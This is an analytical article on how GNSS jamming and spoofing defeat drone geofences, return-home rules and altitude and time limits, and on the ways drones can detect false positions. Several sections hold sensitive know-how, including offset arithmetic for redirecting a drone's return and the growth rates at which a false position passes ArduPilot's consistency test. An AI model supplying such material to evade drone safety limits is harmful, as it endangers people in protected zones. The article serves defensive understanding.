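The drone can keep itself level with its gyroscopes and accelerometers, and a barometer gives it its height. But a level multicopter pushes air straight down and has nothing to resist the wind with. It speeds up until it is moving with the air around it. In a wind of 8 metres per second, it travels up to

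8 m/s × 600 s = 4,800 m

in ten minutes, less a few dozen metres for the time it takes to pick up speed. Its distance D from the launch site is then

D = √(r² + s² + 2rs·cos θ)

where r is its starting distance (4 kilometres), s is the drift (4.8 kilometres) and θ is the angle between the wind and the line from the launch site to the drone. If the wind blows straight outwards, D is 8.8 kilometres and the drone crosses the boundary after about two minutes. In a crosswind, D is 6.2 kilometres and the crossing comes after a little over six minutes. If the wind blows straight towards home, the drone passes over the launch site and ends up 800 metres beyond it, still inside the area. Taking all wind directions as equally likely, the drone leaves the area within ten minutes in about 62% of cases. A failsafe that the owner chose to keep the drone in place has carried it across the boundary, and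 the fence that should have reacted is off.

Landing limits the drift but does not prevent it. Descending from 100 metres at 1 metre per second, the drone takes 100 seconds to land and drifts 800 metres, so it comes down at least 200 metres inside the boundary. From 150 metres, it could drift 1,200 metres and land outside. Wind is usually weaker near the ground, so the real drift would be somewhat less. A fixed-wing aircraft circling at a constant bank angle also drifts, because its circles move with the air.

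The margins that owners normally leave inside a fence are far too small for this drift. PX4 v2.0 will add an inner boundary that triggers a milder action before the drone reaches the main fence. For a multicopter, the manual sets the minimum gap between the two boundaries at the stopping distance, v²/2a, where v is the top speed and a is the braking deceleration. A drone that flies at 12 metres per second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 24 metres. The manual recommends adding more for tailwind and position uncertainty, but the drone in the earlier example drifts 24 metres every three seconds.

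### Returning without satellites

A drone that can still roughly estimate its speed and heading could try to fly home by dead reckoning. ArduPilot has offered this for multicopters since version 4.3. The failsafe starts the return 7 to 10 seconds after the drone loses its satellite fix, and the drone lands if it has not arrived within a time limit.

The time limit seriously constrains a drone 4 kilometres out. At 12 metres per second in still air, it needs about five and a half minutes to get back. Against a headwind of 8 metres per second, it covers only 4 metres of ground per second and needs almost 17 minutes. Under the test instructions, the owner must check that the estimator has a wind estimate before switching off GPS. If that estimate is wrong by 1 metre per second, the drone misses its home point by about 330 metres in still air and by a kilometre in the headwind. The manual's recommended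 time limit is the longest period for which the drone can stay under control without GPS, which the owner has to find out by flying it.

Researchers have also proposed retracing the outward route. Rigoni, Scremin and Conti (2024), in *Towards a Self-rescuing System for UAVs Under GNSS Attack*, fitted a DJI Mavic 3 Classic, a commercial quadcopter, with a small wind sensor and made ten flights within 300 metres of the pilot. The drone logged its northward and eastward speeds. Their system would replay these speeds in reverse order, with a correction for the difference in wind between the outward and return flights. The recorded speed had a weight of 90% and the correction 10%.

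The average error at the end of the computed return was 14 metres north to south and 3.25 metres east to west. Rigoni and colleagues then multiplied the return wind by random factors to test the effect of a change in the weather. One flight ended about 28 metres from the start when the wind was two to three times as strong, and about 55 metres away when it was three to five times as strong. They consider such a large change unlikely within a flight of 10 to 15 minutes.

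These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because no drone flew the return. DJI's restrictions kept the researchers from installing their software on the drone, so they calculated the routes on a laptop afterwards, using wind data from the outward flight. With the wind correction switched off, the error was exactly zero, because the program added up a list of speeds and then subtracted the same list. The 14 metres measure only how far the correction moved the calculated end point, so they cannot be used to predict how far from its pilot a real drone would land. DJI also does not disclose how it computes the recorded speeds. If satellite data contribute to them, a jammed drone would have trouble reproducing the same speeds on the way back.

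Rigoni and colleagues tried a second method, in which a regression model predicts the drone's speed from the wind and the drone flies straight home. They report that the drone returned to its start in every experiment, although these returns were also only calculated. They prefer this method where there is time to collect data beforehand. The wind explained 59% of the variation in northward speed and 32% in eastward speed, so the model's predictions could still have large errors.

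Al-Soufi, Demirsoy and Gelal Soyak (2024), in *An Implementation-Based Study of the Detection of and Recovery from GPS Spoofing*, tested a return flight without GPS. They built a drone called Tale, which uses the PX4 autopilot and records the direction and length of each leg of its route. When Tale detects an attack, it switches off GPS and flies the legs in reverse, a function they call "Return-to-Start". They report that Tale returned to its starting position every time under three patterns of intermittent jamming and one of continuous jamming.

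A commercial drone went through the same tests for comparison. It hovered during short bursts of jamming and flew on in the pauses. Longer bursts made it land and take off again, and continuous jamming made it land and stay down. It had a function for flying back to the last place with a good satellite signal, but it relied on GPS coordinates to do so.

The experiments show that a small drone can retrace a short route by itself, but not how precisely, because Al-Soufi and colleagues give neither the landing error nor the wind on the day. Tale also cuts its own control link when it detects an attack and restores it only once it is back at the start, so the operator can't intervene if the drone drifts towards a forbidden area on the way. If the battery is too low for the whole route, the drone makes a forced landing or falls.

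PX4 has since added an experimental option, in v1.17, that lets a drone keep flying through intermittent jamming instead of returning home. *GNSS-Degraded & Denied Flight ("Dead-Reckoning" Mode)* explains that, by default, the estimator resets if it loses satellite navigation and has no other source of position, which can end the mission. In the new mode, the estimator ignores satellite data flagged as unreliable and continues with other sensors, such as optical flow. When good satellite data return, it blends them back in, and the drone may jerk if the estimate has drifted. PX4 v1.18 can combine up to four external sources of position.

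With these additions, a drone can keep estimating its position during jamming, so it can still enforce its geofence. But the mode requires a second sensor that measures position or velocity, and according to PX4, the mode has had little real-world testing. It also needs a reliable satellite signal before take-off, so it doesn't help a crew that has to launch inside a jammed area.

### Why crews switch the limits off

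Many Ukrainian crews switched off satellite-dependent automation in the summer of 2023, but Defense Update does not specify which functions they turned off or what software the drones ran. ArduPilot's rules show how a fence could be among them. With the fence on, an ArduPilot multicopter will not start its motors until it has a satellite lock. A crew under constant jamming could either wait for a lock that may never come or turn off the check that requires one. ArduPilot tells owners who disable either that check or the estimator failsafe to disable the fence as well, because the fence cannot work properly without them.

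Turning the fence off is easy. In ArduPilot, an owner can set a switch on the hand controller to enable or disable every fence on the drone at once, and the ground station can do the same by radio command. The crew can turn the fences back on just as easily after leaving the jammed area, but somebody has to remember to do it. A fence that a crew turned off for good reason may still be off days later, when the satellite signal is fine and the drone is flying near a hospital.

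The loss may be modest for a small drone that a pilot flies by camera over a few kilometres, because the pilot can see roughly where the drone is and the battery limits its range. But Defense Update notes that flying by camera is itself vulnerable to jamming and loss of the link. If the video fails after the crew has disabled both the geofence and the return-home rule, no position-based limit remains on the drone.

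## How can a false position trigger, disable or redirect a limit?

A spoofed drone still has a position estimate, so its software keeps checking the geofence and steering by that estimate. No failsafe starts as long as the estimator accepts the counterfeit signals. A false position can make the drone land where its owner allowed it to fly, enter an area its owner closed to it, or return "home" to the wrong place. Limits on altitude and time are also vulnerable, because the receiver computes both from the same signals.

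### The arithmetic of a constant offset

Suppose the receiver reports the true position p plus a constant offset d, and the estimator accepts it. The position estimate is then

p̂ = p + d

The autopilot steers until the estimate matches the destination. If the drone is returning to home point h, it stops when p + d = h, which means that it is really at

p = h − d

If a drone's false position stays 3 kilometres east of its true position, the drone flies its whole route 3 kilometres too far west and lands 3 kilometres west of its home point.

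The boundaries shift as well. The software accepts a position if p + d lies inside the keep-in area A, and that is true exactly when p lies inside a copy of A moved by −d. Keep-out areas and no-strike zones move in the same way. Take a keep-out circle with a radius of 500 metres around a hospital. Under an offset, the software protects a displaced circle, and the share of the real circle that still lies inside it is

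(2/π) × [arccos(x) − x√(1 − x²)], with x = |d| / 2r

where |d| is the size of the offset and r is the radius. An offset of 200 metres leaves about 75% of the real circle protected, and one of 800 metres leaves about 10%. At a kilometre or more, nothing is left. The software also keeps the drone out of an equal area of ground on the other side that nobody meant to protect.

The effect of a false position on a no-strike zone depends on how the drone finds its target. If the drone flies to stored coordinates outside the zone, it passes the check, but its weapon lands at the target minus d, where d is the offset from the drone's true position to its false one. That point may be inside the zone. If the drone finds its target by camera, the camera guides the weapon to the real target, but the drone calculates the target's coordinates from its own false position and so checks a point displaced by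 d.

A geofence gives little protection against a false position if the drone is following a planned route, because the route and the fence shift together. If the route stays 2 kilometres inside a border and an offset moves the drone's real track 5 kilometres towards the neighbouring country, the drone flies 3 kilometres beyond the border. Its estimated position stays on the planned route, so the fence never triggers. A fence works better against a mistyped waypoint or a strong gust, because the estimated position then leaves the permitted area.

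If spoofing began before take-off and the offset has not changed since, the error cancels out when the drone returns home. The drone stored its home point with the same offset, so it returns to the true location. A simple circular fence around the home point is also in the right place, but fences that the owner drew on a map are still displaced.

To hold the offset constant, a spoofer also has to track the drone and keep adjusting the signals. A single transmitter sends the same signals to every receiver in range, so they all compute roughly the same false position, wherever they are. If a drone flies a kilometre west, its false position stays put and the offset changes by a kilometre. Tracking is unnecessary if the aim is only to push every drone in range the same way, as may have happened to some of the drones that reached Estonia in 2026.

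### False breaches, missed breaches and redirected returns

To cause a false breach, an attacker has to move the drone's estimated position across a boundary while the drone itself is still on the permitted side. The effect depends on how the owner chose to have the drone respond to a breach. If it lands, the attacker may capture it intact. *Tractor Beam* (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019), a study of drone takeovers by spoofing, reports that Huang and Yang forced a DJI drone to land in 2015 by moving its computed position into a no-fly zone. If the owner chose flight termination, a single false breach destroys the drone.

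An opponent may want a geofence to miss a breach so that the drone causes an incident in a neutral country or hits something its owner must not hit. The drone's own pilot may also want this, to get past the manufacturer's built-in no-fly zone. Modified firmware that removes the geofence is available for some drones, and using it is easier than spoofing.

A redirected return takes two steps. The attacker first jams the control link, which triggers the return-home rule and leaves the operator unable to intervene. The false position then decides where the return ends. To bring the drone down at a place c, the attacker needs an offset of

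d = h − c

so the offset must be as large as the whole distance between the real home point and the landing place. Stealing a small drone 500 metres from its pilot takes an offset of a few hundred metres. A long-range aircraft might need one of several hundred kilometres, and the estimator has to accept it.

An attacker can also redirect some consumer drones by falsifying the position of the pilot's phone. Noh and colleagues describe a 2016 demonstration in which Luo did this to a DJI Phantom 3 Advanced set to follow the phone's reported position. If the drone's own receiver is accurate and the phone's position is shifted by d, the drone ends up displaced by +d. Spoofing the drone's own receiver usually displaces it in the opposite direction.

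Noh and colleagues consider spoofing the phone impractical because the spoofer would have to reach the phone without affecting the drone, and usually doesn't know where the phone is. *Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers* (Kumar, Kasbekar and Maity, 2022) later reported that a DJI Mavic 2 Pro rejected counterfeit signals that the phone controlling it accepted, which makes the first difficulty look smaller. Protecting the drone's receiver is therefore not enough if the drone takes its home point from the phone.

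### False altitude and false time

A vertical offset works in the same way as a horizontal one. If the computed height is z metres too high, a ceiling of H metres takes effect at a true height of H − z. For example, suppose a 300-metre ceiling keeps small drones below helicopters. A drone flying at 100 metres registers as breaching the ceiling if its computed height is 250 metres too high, but if the computed height is 250 metres too low, the drone can climb to 550 metres, among the helicopters, without registering a breach. Some owners might want a drone to destroy itself outside its permitted heights, to keep it out of enemy hands, and a false altitude could then trigger the self-destruction. This is inferred from how such a rule would work, not from a reported attack.

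A barometer makes this much harder, but it fully protects the height estimate only if satellite data can't affect that estimate in some other way. In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe a test in which satellite data could. On 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, they tested a spoofer on a Hornet Mini drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The drone was about a metre and a half long and similar to those that police forces used. It hovered about 18 metres above the ground, some 620 metres from the transmitter.

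The Hornet Mini's estimator measured height only with an altimeter, but it used the satellite receiver's vertical speed to predict height between altimeter readings. The counterfeit signals made the drone appear to be rising, so the flight controller made it descend. In the last three demonstrations, the drone dropped sharply towards the ground while a safety pilot stood by to take over. A minimum-altitude limit that checked the same estimate would have reacted late, if at all.

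A false time also shifts time limits. If the receiver reports the true time plus τ, a time window opens and closes earlier by τ. Suppose a drone may attack a bridge only during a curfew from 22:00 to 05:00. If its clock were three hours fast, it could attack at 19:00, when people are still crossing. It could not attack at all if its clock always showed a time in the afternoon.

A jump in satellite time may also disrupt software that assumes time only moves forward. If the clock jumps back, a program that measures intervals by subtracting one satellite time from another gets a negative result and may then stop or wait for hours. Programmers can avoid this by timing intervals with an internal clock that counts up from power-on. Shepard and colleagues warn that spoofers can manipulate satellite timing, but their warning concerns power grids and communications networks. The takeover experiments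 on drones falsified position and speed, so the effect of false time on a drone's limits is inferred rather than tested.

### Steering a drone with false signals

Forcing a drone down takes far less control than leading it to a chosen place. Normally, the autopilot measures how the drone has moved and corrects its course. Spoofing breaks this feedback loop because the measured movement is no longer real. As Shepard and colleagues explain, the person running the spoofer has to close the loop instead. That requires knowing the drone's true location to within metres at all times, estimating where the autopilot is steering the drone, and predicting how it will respond. The team achieved three-dimensional control for short periods and concluded that fine control was difficult, though making a drone crash was not.

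Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014), in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, proposed showing a drone a false acceleration in one direction so that it would accelerate in the opposite direction. In simulation, this moved the drone roughly as intended. Noh and colleagues object that the drone's direction kept changing in ways the attacker could neither predict nor control. They also point out that the simulated drone lacked the failsafe for bad satellite data that real drones have.

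Noh and colleagues, most of them at the Korean university KAIST, therefore began by studying the drones' failsafes. With government approval, they transmitted fake signals to four consumer drones flying planned routes and watched what each did when it lost the genuine signal and later locked on to the fake one.

| Drone | After losing the genuine signal | After locking on to the counterfeit signal | Result of the takeover tests |
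|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Phantom 3 Standard | Holds altitude by barometer | Hovers by satellite position | Ten flights: eight within 10° of the intended direction, the worst about 19° off |
| DJI Phantom 4 | Hovers using its optical sensors | Hovers by satellite position | Ten flights, all within 3° |
| Parrot Bebop 2 | Hovers | Resumes its planned route | Ten flights, all within 10°, average error about 5° |
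| 3DR Solo | Holds altitude by barometer | Stays in the failsafe until the pilot chooses another mode | Simulation only, from 15 false starting positions: within 9° |

The DJI drones tried to hover in place, so when the false position moved east, they flew west to compensate. The Bebop 2 calculated the direction to its next waypoint from the false position, so a false position due south of the waypoint sent the drone north, wherever it really was.

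These drones were vulnerable because of how they recovered from signal loss. Designers expect satellite reception to drop out between tall buildings and come back, so the software accepts whatever signal it receives next. By contrast, counterfeit signals had no further effect on the 3DR Solo once its failsafe had started. An attacker would have had to take over the receiver without ever interrupting its reception. That is much harder, which may be why this takeover was only simulated. However, the Solo drifts with the wind while it holds altitude. A drone that rejects returning signals is safer against crude spoofing, but after ordinary jamming it also has no satellite position until a pilot steps in.

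The flights were short, and a second drone filmed them from above. In the Bebop tests, the team knew the drone's destination, which a real defender would have to estimate. An error of 10° puts a drone about 175 metres off course after a kilometre, but the attacker can adjust the false signals along the way.

A simulation study, Chen, Dong and Duan's *DPM*, aimed for more precise control. It ran ArduPilot's flight software on a computer with a simulated drone and fed in false satellite positions as messages. The results confirm the offset arithmetic. When the false position was always the true position plus a constant, the drone moved sideways and settled on a track parallel to its planned one, at a distance equal to the offset. In Chen and colleagues' model, the gap between the false fix and the drone's estimate after t satellite fixes is

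Δₜ = (1 − K)ᵗ × I

where I is the offset and K is the estimator's gain, the weight that it gives to each fix. In their simulations K was a little under 0.05, with ten fixes a second, so about nine-tenths of the shift would take place within five seconds.

ArduPilot rejects a fix that is too far from its predicted position, which limits the size of a constant offset. An attacker who wants a bigger shift has to increase the offset gradually. In one demonstration, a simulated drone was flying at 4 metres per second to a point 500 metres north and 500 metres east. Its estimated position followed the planned track to the destination, but the drone was actually about 100 metres south of there. In 50 seconds, Chen and colleagues could produce a displacement of at most 157 to 177 metres without setting off an alarm, depending on the direction and the version of the attack.

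That is a little over 3 metres per second. At that rate, a drone flying parallel to a boundary would cross a 24-metre safety margin in about seven seconds. If the rate held for ten minutes, which is longer than any of the simulated attacks, the drone would be about 2 kilometres off course. The final positions were within 1.5% of the predictions, but this is weak evidence of how precise a real attack would be, because the simulated attacker always knew the drone's planned track and exact position and never had to capture a receiver by radio.

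### What newer drones changed

The targets in the 2012 test and the 2019 experiments were civilian drones, most of them with simple receivers. A second satellite system helped protect the Phantom 4. Spoofing GPS alone did not take over the drone because it was also receiving the Russian GLONASS, so Noh and colleagues had to jam GLONASS before it would accept the false GPS signal. The spoofers recorded off Gdańsk in 2025 used the same combination of jamming and spoofing.

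By 2022 some drones had become harder to spoof. Kumar and colleagues reviewed seven earlier successful attacks on commercial drones. Most had taken place indoors, out of reach of genuine satellite signals, against drones that were hovering or on the ground. They then transmitted counterfeit signals at a DJI Mavic 2 Pro, which did not accept them indoors or outdoors. They concluded that DJI had fixed the old vulnerability and assumed it had added a countermeasure in a firmware update, but couldn't find out which one.

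That conclusion is probably too broad. Kumar and colleagues ran the experiment near Madurai in southern India and broadcast positions in Mumbai, about 1,200 kilometres away. They also did not try to synchronise the counterfeit signals with the genuine ones. A very simple check on the drone can reject a sudden jump of 1,200 kilometres but might accept a shift of 20 metres.

In *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022) tested popular DJI and Autel drones in a controlled chamber. They built a signal generator that let a person change the false track while the drone was flying, for example with a joystick. They concluded that spoofing still worked on these drones, but that full control required careful manipulation of the signals in real time.

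The difficulty comes partly from the drone's other sensors. A downward camera can show that the drone is moving west while the satellite data show it hovering. The autopilot may then reject the satellite data, or react to the conflict in a way the attacker didn't expect, and the drone can crash. In a chamber the attacker can see the drone, but a soldier trying to steer a small drone several kilometres away would need a radar or camera that could follow it to within metres. Precise takeover is therefore an unlikely explanation for most battlefield incidents. Crude spoofing that makes a drone land, crash or wander doesn't need such tracking.

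Researchers are also trying to make receivers recover during an attack. *SemperFi*, by Sathaye, LaMountain and colleagues, describes a single-antenna receiver that keeps tracking the genuine signals and computes the true position from them. If such receivers become common on drones, a limit could keep working through an attack. With most current designs, detecting the counterfeit signal only leaves the drone without a position, and the failsafes for jamming take over.

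### Airport coordinates in Russia

Before the full-scale war in Ukraine, some Russian spoofing seemed designed to trigger the no-fly zones that manufacturers had built into consumer drones. DJI had such a system by 2015. It compared the drone's GPS position with a map of restricted areas, warned the pilot, and kept the drone from entering them (Fortune, 2015). Airports were the most obvious restricted areas. A spoofer that broadcasts an airport's coordinates gives every receiver in range a position inside the airport's no-fly zone, so a drone near a palace in the middle of a city reacts as if it were over the airport.

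C4ADS (2019), an American non-profit research group, documented the spoofing in its report *Above Us Only Stars*. According to C4ISRNET's *Did Russia spoof coastal GPS to protect Putin from drones* (2019), the group found nearly 10,000 suspected instances in ten places, affecting more than 1,300 civilian navigation systems. The false coordinates were all at airports. C4ADS believes that Russia's Federal Protective Service, which guards senior officials, operates mobile spoofers. It judged the most likely transmitter site for the spoofing on the Black Sea coast to be a "palace" that earlier reports said was built for President Putin.

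C4ISRNET says the spoofers used airport coordinates to exploit drones' built-in limits, while Inside GNSS's *New Report Details GNSS Spoofing Including Denial-of-Service Attacks* says only that this has been "widely suggested". The explanation is plausible, because if any false position would have worked, there would have been no reason to use airports every time. Huang and Yang's test had also already shown that a false position inside a no-fly zone could bring a drone down. However, data from ships and other navigation systems show only which coordinates the spoofers broadcast, and don't establish what happened to nearby drones or what the spoofers' owners intended.

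Serg SSA, a user in Russia, writes on DJI's forum that a drone receiving the coordinates of a no-fly zone lands immediately, whatever the pilot does. He considers other false coordinates dangerous too. Because the false position doesn't change when the drone moves, he says, the drone reacts as though it were fighting a strong headwind, speeds up its motors and becomes uncontrollable. His post is undated and includes no flight data, but his description agrees with the arithmetic of a fixed false position. It also suggests that a spoofer doesn't need an airport's coordinates to keep drones away, though using them adds a forced landing, which is more predictable than a drone out of control.

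DJI has since removed the mandatory limit in some countries. According to DJI (2025), its apps in the United States began showing the former no-fly zones as "Enhanced Warning Zones" on 13 January 2025, using official Federal Aviation Administration data. The company had made similar changes in the European Union in 2024. According to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*, pilots get a warning and decide for themselves whether to fly on, even around airports, power plants and the White House.

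A drone with the new settings should no longer land because of false airport coordinates, but it may still drift or crash because the false position still affects its steering. These announcements cover the United States and parts of Europe, so they don't show how a DJI drone behaves over Russia. An opponent can use a false position to trigger a limit that the pilot can't override. Replacing that limit with a warning the pilot can dismiss gives the opponent much less to exploit, but it also stops fewer careless and malicious pilots.

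It is unclear whether Russian spoofers still use airport coordinates against small drones. Spire's *GNSS interference report* (2025), by a company that sells satellite navigation data, shows interference around Moscow peaking on 7 to 9 May 2025, during the Victory Day celebrations, but its data cover only aircraft with degraded position quality and do not include the false coordinates. The tracks that Lo and colleagues recorded in 2024 and 2025 seemed aimed at fixed-wing drones and cruise missiles. A Shahed is unlikely to carry a consumer drone maker's map of airports, so giving it an airport's coordinates would be no more useful than giving it other false ones.

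### Iran and the RQ-170

The most famous claim of a redirected return concerns an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy surveillance drone flown by the CIA. Iran captured it in December 2011 with only minor damage to its underside. Shepard and colleagues quote an Iranian engineer who said in an interview that Iran first jammed the drone's communication links. He said the drone then switched to an autopilot mode that relied only on GPS to return to its base in Afghanistan. According to him, Iran fed it false coordinates, and it landed in Iran while its computed position was close to that base.

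The Iranian account is consistent with a redirected return, but Shepard and colleagues call the claims "highly questionable", mainly because the drone should have been using encrypted military GPS signals, which are extremely difficult to counterfeit. They mention a conjecture by other experts that could answer this objection. If the drone's software fell back on civil GPS when it lost the military signals, Iran could have jammed the military signals and spoofed the civil ones. Nobody has shown publicly that the designers of this secret aircraft allowed such a fallback.

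The size of the offset is another difficulty. If the drone came down 100 kilometres from its base, its position estimate must have been off by that much when it landed. At the rate Chen and colleagues achieved against ArduPilot, an undetected offset of that size would take more than eight hours to build up. A large military drone probably also carries better accelerometers and gyroscopes than a consumer model, which would make a false track easier to detect. Iran could have avoided the slow build-up if the drone accepted a distant position after a long period of jamming, but that is another assumption about the drone's software.

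A drone that lands automatically at its base is set for the altitude of the runway there, so false coordinates could also bring it down on ground of a different height. If the ground in Iran was 50 metres higher than the runway, the drone would have hit it while still descending at its approach speed. Shepard and colleagues think a rough landing probably caused the damage to the underside. An error in height could explain a rough landing, but so could an emergency landing after a technical fault, without any spoofing.

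The 2012 White Sands test took place six months after the capture. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* says the Iranian case underscored the fear of spoofing without proving it, and calls the university's own test the first unequivocal demonstration that a spoofer could commandeer a drone. The test used a hovering civilian drone with an unencrypted receiver, so it can't confirm what happened to a military aircraft on a long flight. Chen and colleagues note that the details of the capture have never come out. Iran undoubtedly got the drone, but there is no public proof that it jammed the link, that the return-home rule then took over, or that false coordinates determined where the drone landed.

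## Can a drone tell that its satellite position is false?

A drone whose receiver has locked on to counterfeit signals can detect this only by comparing the satellite position with something else. It can use its own measured motion, other satellites, the direction the signals come from, or a code that the spoofer cannot forge. Each comparison works only if the attacker has not also falsified the information it relies on.

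### The consistency test

ArduPilot compares every satellite fix with the position that its estimator has predicted from the drone's measured motion. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* calls the gap between the prediction and the satellite position the innovation. The software squares this gap, scales it by the error it expects, and compares the result with a threshold. For the two horizontal axes together, the test value is

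d² = (Δx/σₓ)² + (Δy/σᵧ)²

where Δx and Δy are the gaps to the east and north, and σₓ and σᵧ are the expected errors on each axis, combining the uncertainty of the prediction with that of the fix.

If the signals are genuine and the errors follow a normal distribution, d² exceeds 13.8 for one fix in a thousand. A threshold of 13.8 therefore accepts 99.9% of genuine fixes. With a combined error of 3 metres on each axis, the test rejects any fix that is further from the prediction than

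3 × √13.8 ≈ 11 metres

If a spoofer suddenly moves the position by 50 metres, d² is about 278 and the estimator ignores the fix. ArduPilot logs the test result as a ratio, with 1 as the rejection threshold. According to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, which covers an older version of the estimator, the ratio is typically below 0.3 in flight with good sensors.

A false position that starts at the true one and moves away slowly can pass this test. The estimator accepts each fix, shifts its estimate a little towards it, and makes the next prediction from the shifted estimate. In a simple filter that corrects only position, the gap settles at

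gap = v × Δt / K

where v is the speed at which the offset grows, Δt is the time between fixes and K is the weight that the estimator gives each fix. With ten fixes a second and a K of 0.05, roughly the values in Chen and colleagues' simulations, the gap in metres is twice the speed in metres per second.

| Growth of the offset | Gap at each fix | d² (limit 13.8) | Result after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
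| 0.2 m/s | 0.4 m | 0.02 | Accepted, 120 m off |
| 1 m/s | 2 m | 0.44 | Accepted, 600 m off |
| 3 m/s | 6 m | 4 | Mostly accepted, up to 1,800 m off |
| 6 m/s | 12 m | 16 | Mostly rejected once the gap has built up |

An offset of 600 metres leaves only 28% of a circle with a 500-metre radius around a hospital protected. These figures are rough, because real autopilots also check the satellite receiver's speed against the predicted speed. But Chen and colleagues managed a little over 3 metres per second against ArduPilot's flight software, within the same range.

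The 11-metre limit also widens when the drone has had no fixes for a while, because its prediction becomes less certain and the expected error rises. At an expected error of 30 metres, the test accepts a fix up to 111 metres from the predicted position. Jamming therefore makes it easier for a false position to pass afterwards.

A second measurement of motion, such as one from a downward-facing camera, makes a slow spoofing attack harder. But a difference of only a few centimetres per second between the camera's measurements and the satellite fixes may be smaller than the camera's error, and the camera may have nothing to track over water or in darkness.

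PX4 can run several estimators at once, each with a different combination of inertial sensors and compasses, and use the one whose data agree best. Comparing the estimators can expose a faulty gyroscope but not a false satellite position, because they all receive the same false position.

### Comparing the signals with one another

A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and can use any others to check the result. If one of eight measured distances is wrong by a kilometre, no single position fits all eight, and the receiver can look for the distance that doesn't fit the others. This check, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, works well against a faulty satellite because the other signals are genuine, but it doesn't work against a spoofer that imitates every satellite in view, because the false distances all fit the same false position.

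The receiver can also compute one position from GPS and another from Galileo, then compare them. Jamming every constellation except GPS, as happened off Gdańsk in 2025, prevents that comparison. Losing three constellations while the fourth still works well is suspicious, but a jammer that covers only some frequencies could have the same effect.

Another option is to put several receivers on one airframe. Li and Song (2025), in *GPS Spoofing on UAV Simulation using Ardupilot*, describe receivers in different places as one of the key defences against spoofing. The method works because all signals from a single spoofing antenna travel along the same path. If one receiver is a metre further from that antenna, every signal reaches it later by the same amount, and its software treats the equal delay as a clock error. Two receivers at opposite ends of a wing therefore compute the same position,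 when their positions should be a wingspan apart.

Small drones have little room to space two receivers apart. If the receivers are 40 centimetres apart and each position has a random error of a metre or more, a single pair of fixes cannot show whether the separation is 40 centimetres or zero. Receivers can measure the separation much more finely from the phase of the radio wave, which has a wavelength of about 19 centimetres for the main civil GPS signal. The check still assumes that all the false signals come from a single antenna.

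### Antennas that sense direction

A controlled reception pattern antenna is an array of small antenna elements whose outputs the receiver combines. A signal from the side reaches one element slightly before the next. For two elements a distance s apart, the difference in phase is

φ = 2π × s × sin θ / λ

where λ is the wavelength and θ is the angle between the signal and a line at right angles to the array. Suppose the elements lie flat on top of the drone, half a wavelength (9.5 centimetres) apart. A signal from directly overhead reaches both in step, so adding the outputs makes it stronger. A signal from the horizon, along the line of the elements, arrives half a cycle out of step and cancels itself out. By adjusting the phase and strength of each output before adding them, the receiver can turn this blind spot towards a jammer or spoofer.

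An antenna array with N elements can cancel at most N − 1 interference sources in different directions, so four elements can cancel up to three. The array can also detect spoofing, because genuine signals come from all over the sky, while those from a single spoofer all come from one direction, often near or below the horizon.

Unlike the software checks, this kind of antenna can keep providing the drone's position during an attack, and it works against jamming as well as spoofing. It fails if there are more attacking transmitters than it can cancel, or if they lie in the same directions as the satellites. Zeng and colleagues also note that large arrays are hard to fit on drones because payload and computing power are limited.

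Engineers are still working on antennas for this purpose. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *UAV Navigation-Grupo Oesía explores LEO satellite signals for GPS-denied drone navigation* describes a Spanish-led project to navigate by signals from low-orbit communications satellites. The project's electronically steered antennas focus on a narrow part of the sky, which could make them more resistant to interference than ordinary satellite navigation antennas. The consortium has not yet tested the approach in realistic flight conditions.

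### Encrypted and authenticated signals

Encrypted military GPS signals protect a drone only if it has a suitable receiver and its owner is willing to put secret keys on it. An owner may hesitate to put them on a cheap attack drone that could come down intact in enemy territory. Galileo has a similar service for governments, which the European Space Agency describes as more robust against jamming and spoofing than the open services.

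Encryption does not stop an attacker from rebroadcasting genuine signals, which ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* calls meaconing. In the simplest form, one antenna captures all the signals and another sends them out together. The signals all have the same extra delay, so the drone computes the position of the antenna that captured them and a time that is behind by that delay. A drone with a good enough clock of its own may be able to detect the delay.

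Civil receivers now have more limited protection. Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), operational since 24 July 2025, adds a digital signature to the navigation message, which carries each satellite's orbit and clock data. Receivers check the signature using public keys. According to ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026), many existing receivers need only a software update to use it. In outdoor tests in Norway, receivers with OSNMA could tell genuine messages from altered ones.

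The signature does not cover the distance measurements, so an attacker who relays genuine messages with altered timing can still shift the position. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) says OSNMA does not prevent spoofing or protect against jamming, but helps receivers identify false navigation data. The Galileo programme plans to authenticate GPS navigation data in the same way.

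Galileo's Signal Authentication Service is also meant to protect the distance measurement. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* explains that the satellites encrypt part of one signal, and receivers download files containing short stretches of that signal's code. The files are encrypted with keys that Galileo broadcasts only later. A receiver can record the signal, wait for the key, decrypt the file and check whether the code appears in the recording. A spoofer would have to transmit the code before it had the key.

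On 16 September 2026, five satellites broadcast the encrypted signal for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands computed their positions from it. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) says validation will follow in 2027, before the service becomes operational.

A drone would have to load the code files before take-off or receive them in flight over a link that may fail. Jamming is a bigger problem. A drone off Gdańsk in 2025 would have lost Galileo to jamming and been left with GPS, whose civil signal has no authentication. Its software could accept a position it couldn't verify or do without one.

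### Drones that check one another

Drones flying in a group can also compare positions with one another. They measure the distances between them by short-range radio and look for a drone whose satellite position doesn't fit. This can expose an attack on a few drones, but not one that shifts the whole group equally, as Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, explained in August 2026. If zᵢ and zⱼ are the reported positions of two drones and the attacker adds the same offset b to both, then

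(zᵢ + b) − (zⱼ + b) = zᵢ − zⱼ

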